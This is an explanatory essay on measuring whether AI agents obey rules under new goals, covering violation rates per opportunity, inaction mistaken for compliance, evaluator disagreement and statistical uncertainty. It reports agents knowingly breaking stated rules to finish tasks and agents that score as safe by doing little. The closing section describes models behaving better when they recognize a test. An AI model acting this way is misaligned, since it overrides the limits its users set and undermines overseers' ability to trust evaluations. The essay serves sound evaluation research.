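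Only violations with the rule in view might show disregard. The 9.33% in the first experiment amounts to 28 runs, and the results for individual tasks imply that all 28 came from one task. Agents broke the rule 78 times in that task, but the rule was missing and the forbidden action available in only 50 of its runs, so at least 28 violations happened with the rule in view. The task was to recover a file using only the lab's own resources, and to report being blocked if that failed. In the other tasks whose instructions the paper quotes, the agent could finish by waiting for someone's approval. Agents may be less likely to follow a rule when obeying it means reporting failure, though one task is too little evidence to establish this.

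Lee and colleagues gave 12 open models the same rule either in the user's request or in a company document that the agent had to read. Under pressure to finish, the models broke 8.5% of the rules in requests and 43.6% of those in documents. In 98.3% of the document violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 document violations sampled, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning, so it had not forgotten the rule. The agents seem to have given the rule less weight than the user's request, and they were more likely to do this when they could not complete the goal without breaking the rule.

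An agent can also break a rule it remembers, even when it gains nothing by doing so. When Zhao and colleagues added the correct rule about the thermometer and similar rules to an agent's prompt, it still broke at least one in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes, the same share as without them. The agent had nothing to gain, because selecting the wrong object first can end the episode immediately. It apparently read the rules but failed to apply them. Testers can identify such cases by checking whether the agent could see the rule and whether breaking it would have helped.

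The Missing Boundary deliberately removed the rules and then offered the forbidden action, so its results do not estimate how often compaction causes violations. An agent that has lost the rule is in nearly the same position as one that never received it, so the 62% is close to what a no-rule control would measure.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries that agents wrote during long programming jobs. The agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost about two. After a summary that dropped a rule, agents broke it before the next summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) after a summary that kept it. This difference could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus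 4.6 runs with a violation, the agent broke a rule before the first summary, so forgetting can't explain those early violations. Real summaries do lose rules, but a lost rule leads to a violation only if the agent later has a reason and an opportunity to break it.

### When a new test is less new than it looks

Held-out tasks can share more with the training tasks than their designers intended. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark that Yu used, all the tasks in a domain share one policy a few pages long. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) point out in *HANDBOOK.md* that a model can absorb such a policy from repeated exposure instead of reading it, so a good score on other tasks from that domain doesn't show that the model would follow a different policy.

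Their own benchmark has 65 office tasks, each with its own version of one of ten company handbooks. The handbooks are 20 to 124 pages long, and the versions differ in details that the task depends on, such as who may approve a dismissal or whether a laboratory result stays valid for six months or twelve. An agent that relies on a remembered handbook will get these details wrong. Every task also offers the same 82 tools, so the agent can't tell from the list which ones it needs.

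Whether exposure to a policy counts as a leak depends on what the test is meant to show. If it is meant to show whether an agent still obeys the lava rule when it fetches a key, the rule should stay the same, because the agent is supposed to have learned it in training. If the developers want to claim that the agent will follow whatever policy they give it, the policy must change. A tester can check both by running each new task twice, once with the familiar policy and once with a version that reverses the relevant permission. An agent that behaves the same way both times has learned the old rule but isn't reading the new one.

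Overlap can also be harder to see. Yu's workspace suite was absent from training, but it shares two tools with the travel suite, and three of its four rules depend on conditions that also appear in the travel policy. Those conditions are whether the user named the target of an action and whether the user asked for the action. An agent that had learned to check both would already know most of what the workspace policy required. This is still transfer to new jobs, but it is weak evidence that the agent can follow an unrelated policy.

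Two combinations of goal and rule can look different but require the same behaviour. Suppose lava and water always lie side by side across the shortcut to the key. An agent that has practised avoiding water on the way to the key will also avoid lava, without having learned to apply the lava rule there. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes a check for such overlap in sequences of text operations. The check runs two sequences on 1,000 inputs, measures how often their outputs match, and groups equivalent sequences so that no group appears in both training and test. A designer could do the same for pairings of goal and rule by computing the best permitted route for each pairing in many rooms. If the routes for a held-out pairing nearly always match those for a training pairing, the rooms need to change before the test can count as new.

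## How should violations be counted so that inaction does not pass for obedience?

When a test changes only the agent's goal, the new goal can make the agent seem more obedient by making it worse at its job. This can happen if the score is simply the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule, because an agent that gets stuck on its way to the key and never comes near any lava gets a perfect score.

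### A worked example

Suppose an agent that has learned not to touch lava makes 100 runs with its old goal, the ball, and 100 with a new goal, the key. Each run has at most one opportunity to take a shortcut across the lava. As a control, the testers repeat both sets of runs without stating the rule.

| | Ball (old goal) | Key (new goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that reach an opportunity | 80 | 40 |
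| Runs that break the rule | 4 | 8 |
| Violations per run | 4% | 8% |
| Violations per opportunity | 4/80 = 5% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Opportunities taken with no rule stated | 75% | 75% |
| Effect of the rule | 75 − 5 = 70 points | 75 − 20 = 55 points |

The rate per run doubles, but the rate per opportunity quadruples, because the agent reached the lava only half as often on its way to the key. If it had had only 10 opportunities to break the rule and had broken it 3 times, the rate per run would have fallen to 3% while the rate per opportunity rose to 30%.

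The bottom row compares how often the agent crosses with and without the rule. The rule prevents 70 crossings per 100 opportunities with the old goal and 55 with the new one, so the agent retains 55/70 = 79% of the rule's effect. That figure depends heavily on how often the agent crosses without the rule. If it crossed at only 25% of opportunities on the way to the key when no rule was stated, the rule would prevent only 5 crossings per 100 opportunities, and the agent would retain 7% of the effect with the same 8 violations.

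An operator can still use the rate per run to estimate how many violations to expect from the agent on this job as it stands, but the rate doesn't measure transfer.

### Why the rate per opportunity can mislead too

The agent's own behaviour affects which runs reach an opportunity. Suppose the agent is as careful on the way to the key as it was with the ball, but it spots the lava from further away. In 40 of the 80 runs that would have led to an opportunity, it now takes a route that never goes near the lava, and it still crosses in the same 4 runs as before. Its violation rate per opportunity rises from 4/80 = 5% to 4/40 = 10%, although it crosses no more often. The rate can also look too low, because an agent that gets lost in difficult rooms may reach the lava only in easy ones, where the detour is obvious.

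Medical researchers face the same problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a treatment that saves more weak patients than the alternative. Its survivors therefore include more weak people, so comparing survivors from the two groups is not a fair test of the treatment. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that random assignment does not prevent this, because the selection happens after treatment.

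The remedy is to start every run at the decision point. The testers put the agent next to the lava, with the shortcut ahead of it and the detour open, and ask for the ball in half the runs and the key in the other half. Every run then contains one opportunity to break the rule, whatever the agent would have done earlier. For a language model, testers can use a recorded job that stops just before the forbidden tool call becomes useful, similar to the 41 situations in Yu's small test.

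An agent that starts from a history another model wrote might be in a position it would never have reached by itself, and that history can influence its next move. Testers therefore still need full runs to find out how often the agent gets into such positions.

### Four measures to report together

Suppose testers compare four agents, again with invented numbers. In 100 runs, the rule forbids crossing the lava and a safe detour is available. In another 100, the agent has fireproof boots, so it may cross the lava to reach the goal on the other side. The last column comes from the runs with boots, and the other columns come from the runs without them.

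| Agent | Goal reached | Violations per opportunity | Goal reached without a violation | Permitted crossings made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never steps on lava | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Always takes the shortcut | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly follows the rule | 95% | 5% | 90% | 95% |

Ranking the agents by violations alone would put the one that stands still in joint first place, and ranking them by completion alone would favour the one that always takes the shortcut. Even if only completions without a violation count, the agent that never steps on lava ranks above the one that mostly follows the rule, and only the last column shows that the higher-ranked agent has learned a blanket ban.

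Several benchmarks already report some of these measures. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to violations per opportunity. It tests robots on household tasks with rules such as holding an object steadily from grasp to release. Each grasp triggers that rule once, and the score is violations divided by triggers, reported separately from task success. A trigger is broader than an opportunity, because dropping a bottle rarely helps a robot finish its task. A flat prohibition such as "never step on lava" also has no natural trigger, so testers have to define one, such as being within two steps of a shortcut across lava.

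Huang and colleagues calculate an overall score by dividing the total violations of all the rules by the total triggers, which can hide frequent violations of a rule that rarely applies. If a robot breaks one rule in 9 of 900 cases and another in 50 of 100, its overall rate is 5.9%.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) measures how often web agents complete tasks without violating a policy. Three agents finished 24.3% of their tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so more than a third of the apparent successes broke a policy. The share of tasks finished without a violation fell from 18.2% with one policy in force to 7.1% with five or more.

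The severity of a violation may also matter. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives the example of two robots that exceed a force limit of 200 newtons, one pressing with 201 newtons and the other with 500. A count of violations treats them alike, so the benchmark also scores how far each robot exceeded the limit.

### Breaking no rule and still failing the job

The clearest recent example of the gap between compliance and completion is *CRM-Agent-Bench*, by Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026). Its 555 tasks involve customer records, refunds, bookings and similar business, and programs check most of what the agent does. In 165 of the tasks, the agent must also avoid a forbidden action, a forbidden input to a tool or a change to a protected record. Sixteen systems attempted each of these tasks once:

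| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Broke no prohibition but failed the task | 644 | 24.4% |
| Broke a prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

The systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of trials, but almost three-quarters of their failures, 644 trials, involved no violation. Those failures include wrong actions and poor replies as well as inaction. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best compliance, at 95.2%, but ranked 14th of the 16 systems in overall success. It also made the fewest tool calls, about 2 per task. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning made the most, nearly 8 per task, and tied for the worst compliance, at 84.8%. These results are consistent with doing less leading to fewer violations, but two systems are too few to establish that.

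Banerjee and colleagues list three reasons why a forbidden action might not appear in a record: the model rejected it, the model failed to act, or the model never had access to the necessary tool. To check for the third, they confirmed that all 206 forbidden actions in their tasks correspond to tools that exist in that part of the benchmark. But the software shows the model only some tools at a time, so a forbidden tool could still be missing when the model might have used it.

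They also count an attempt as a violation even if the tool refuses it. Counting only actions that take effect would give the agent credit for the tool's refusal. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of complex cases, while violations took effect in 41%. The two figures come from different versions of the test environment, so the gap between them is approximate.

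A small grid-world study shows more directly how incompetence can look like compliance. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, Potham (2025) gave six language models three rules, one of which was never to pick up a blue key. Llama 4 Scout kept this rule in 95% of its 40 runs, while the more capable Llama 4 Maverick kept it in 30%. But Scout was generally bad at picking things up, so it often kept the rule through incompetence. Potham writes in an online post about the study, *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, that many agents that kept rules this way "were just confused".

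The same problem casts doubt on another of the study's findings. None of the six models ever broke the rule to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door, and Potham suggests that rules may work better when they require an action instead of forbidding one. But according to the post, many agents couldn't handle objects well enough to break this rule either. Counting only the runs in which an agent opened a door would help separate the two explanations.

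Some agents also stopped functioning when given a rule. In a room where red tiles blocked the direct path but a simple detour was open, the average success rate fell from 80% without the rule against red tiles to 14% with it. The models were older and smaller, each condition had ten trials, and, according to the post, reviewers asked for more repetitions and rotated layouts. The results illustrate the scoring problem well, but they don't reliably show how current models would behave.

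Larger benchmarks can also have this flaw. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, bases its main score on how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt and a refusal can count equally as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models on AgentHarm and two other safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the safest AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score of the 18 on a test of difficult science questions. However, the model with the lowest science score was among the less safe, so low capability doesn't guarantee a safe score.

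### Who decides whether the agent broke the rule?

A program can check whether an agent stepped on lava, but many written policies require judgment, and developers often leave that judgment to a language model. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested this approach on 2,160 customer-service runs from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. Two people labelled 120 of the runs, and Im compared their final labels with four automatic evaluators: the benchmark's own scoring, a language model given the conversation, the same model given the policy as well, and a simple check of whether the agent changed the database when it should have.

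The evaluators' judgments of whether the agent had complied with the policy matched the human labels in 59.5% to 67.2% of runs. An evaluator that always answered "compliant" would have matched them in 68.8%. The differences are within the margin of error, so the evaluators may not be worse than one that always answers "compliant", but none was shown to be better. The human labelers also found the question hard, initially giving the same answer in 65% of runs, and in 74% after agreeing on a clearer criterion.

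The language model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, but it passed all 11 runs in which the agent had made a change that the policy required it to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the people considered fully correct. Testers using a lenient judge could miss a fall in obedience on a new goal, while the strict one could report violations that never happened.

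The simple check caught all 11 without using a language model. It compares two facts, which give four possible results:

| | Agent changed the records | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| **The job requires a change** | correct action | missed action |
| **The job requires no change** | premature commitment | correct refusal |

This check takes little effort and keeps inaction from passing for obedience. Yu's airline agent that stopped making changes would have received a "correct refusal" on some jobs and a "missed action" on all the others. Someone must decide in advance whether each job calls for a change, and the check doesn't measure whether a change was the right one. Most of the faulty decisions it did not catch were changes that were expected but had the wrong content or timing.

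A constant answer can also do well because of how testers score the judges. R-Judge, a benchmark for recognizing unsafe behaviour in records of agents' runs, uses a score called F1. It combines recall, the share of unsafe records that a judge catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A judge that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this F1 was higher than those of five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. They also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of unsafe records that a judge labels correctly and the share of safe records that it labels correctly. A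 judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on that measure.

Judges seem to do better with a specific list of what to look for. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of potentially harmful actions for each task, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers in 90.0% of 300 runs. The reviewers had seen the model's verdicts, which may have influenced them. The benchmark also distinguishes between finishing safely, stopping to ask the user, and acting unsafely, but its main score treats the first two as equally safe, so an agent that always stopped to ask would get a perfect score.

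### When the policy has more than one reasonable reading

An agent's actions sometimes differ from a benchmark's answer key because the policy is unclear. The τ²-bench airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows it on better tickets. It also lets customers upgrade from basic economy to a better cabin, but doesn't say whether an agent may upgrade a ticket in order to change the flights. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found 17 such gaps in the airline and retail policies, which affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks.

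Three models succeeded in 37% of their runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, scored 32.4 percentage points lower on the affected tasks, while the other two each scored about 5 points lower. Results on the affected tasks also varied more between attempts. Cao looked for affected tasks only among those that a model had failed at least once, which could explain a little of the gap. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed the upgrade method in one task and ruled it out in another, without changing the policy.

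In a transfer test, the new goal may depend on an unclear clause that the old goal never involved. The agent would then seem to break the rule more often on the new goal, even if it read the policy in the same reasonable way both times. Cao recommends checking the policy for gaps before writing the correct answers, accepting several outcomes where the text allows them, and reporting the affected tasks separately. Rewriting the clause is better because it also fixes future tasks.

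### How much of a difference could be chance?

In the worked example, the agent broke the rule at 4 of 80 opportunities (5%) with the old goal, the ball, and at 8 of 40 (20%) with the new goal, the key. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports such proportions with Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage. Here the 95% intervals are 2.0% to 12.2% for the ball and 10.5% to 34.8% for the key, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger than fourfold.

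Those intervals assume that every run is independent, which is rarely true when agents attempt the same task repeatedly. Suppose the 40 opportunities came from four runs in each of ten rooms, and all 8 violations happened in two rooms where the agent crossed every time. The result is then better counted as two rooms out of ten, which gives an interval of about 6% to 51%. Narrowing that interval would require testing more rooms, because more runs in the same ten would hardly change it.

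Resampling by task accounts for this. Im had 24 runs of each of 90 tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, a computer draws 90 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task it draws, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In a transfer test, the computer should draw rooms and keep each room's ball runs, key runs and runs without the rule together. It can then recalculate the whole comparison, including the 79%, which depends on four separately measured rates.

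Repeated attempts also show how reliable an agent is. In *BARC-Bench*, each model attempted every task five times. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of tasks, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 46.4%. But DeepSeek was safe all five times on only 9.1%, compared with 23.6% for Gemini and 72.7% for GPT-6 Astra. An agent's average can stay the same even when its results on individual tasks change. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different result the second time.

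Running one trained agent repeatedly does not show whether the training method would work again. To find out, developers need to train several agents from different random seeds and resample the agents as well as the tasks. LTL2Action's violation rate on unseen formulas varied widely between seeds, which a single training run would not have shown.

In a grid of many goals and rules, some cells will also look bad by chance. Im ran eight comparisons of agents with and without certain safeguards. Chance alone would produce the most striking difference about 3% of the time. The Holm correction accounts for the number of comparisons by multiplying the smallest of the eight probabilities by eight. This gave 24%, so Im did not count the difference as a real effect.

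### When the agent recognizes the test

None of these calculations corrects for an agent that behaves better because it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 10% of all test runs, but never in the half it recognizes as tests. Its rate in the runs it mistakes for ordinary work is then 20%. Recognizing a test can affect real models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

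A comparison between two goals is least reliable when the agent recognizes one test more easily than the other. If the ball runs look like ordinary work and the key runs look artificial, obedience may seem to transfer perfectly because the agent follows the rules more carefully in the key runs. Starting runs at the decision point can make this worse, since a job that begins right beside a tempting shortcut looks staged. Testers can make the two sets of runs equally realistic and mix in runs where crossing is permitted, so that the presence of lava doesn't reveal the test. They can also compare the results with violation rates from the agent's ordinary use, which the same policy checker can monitor.
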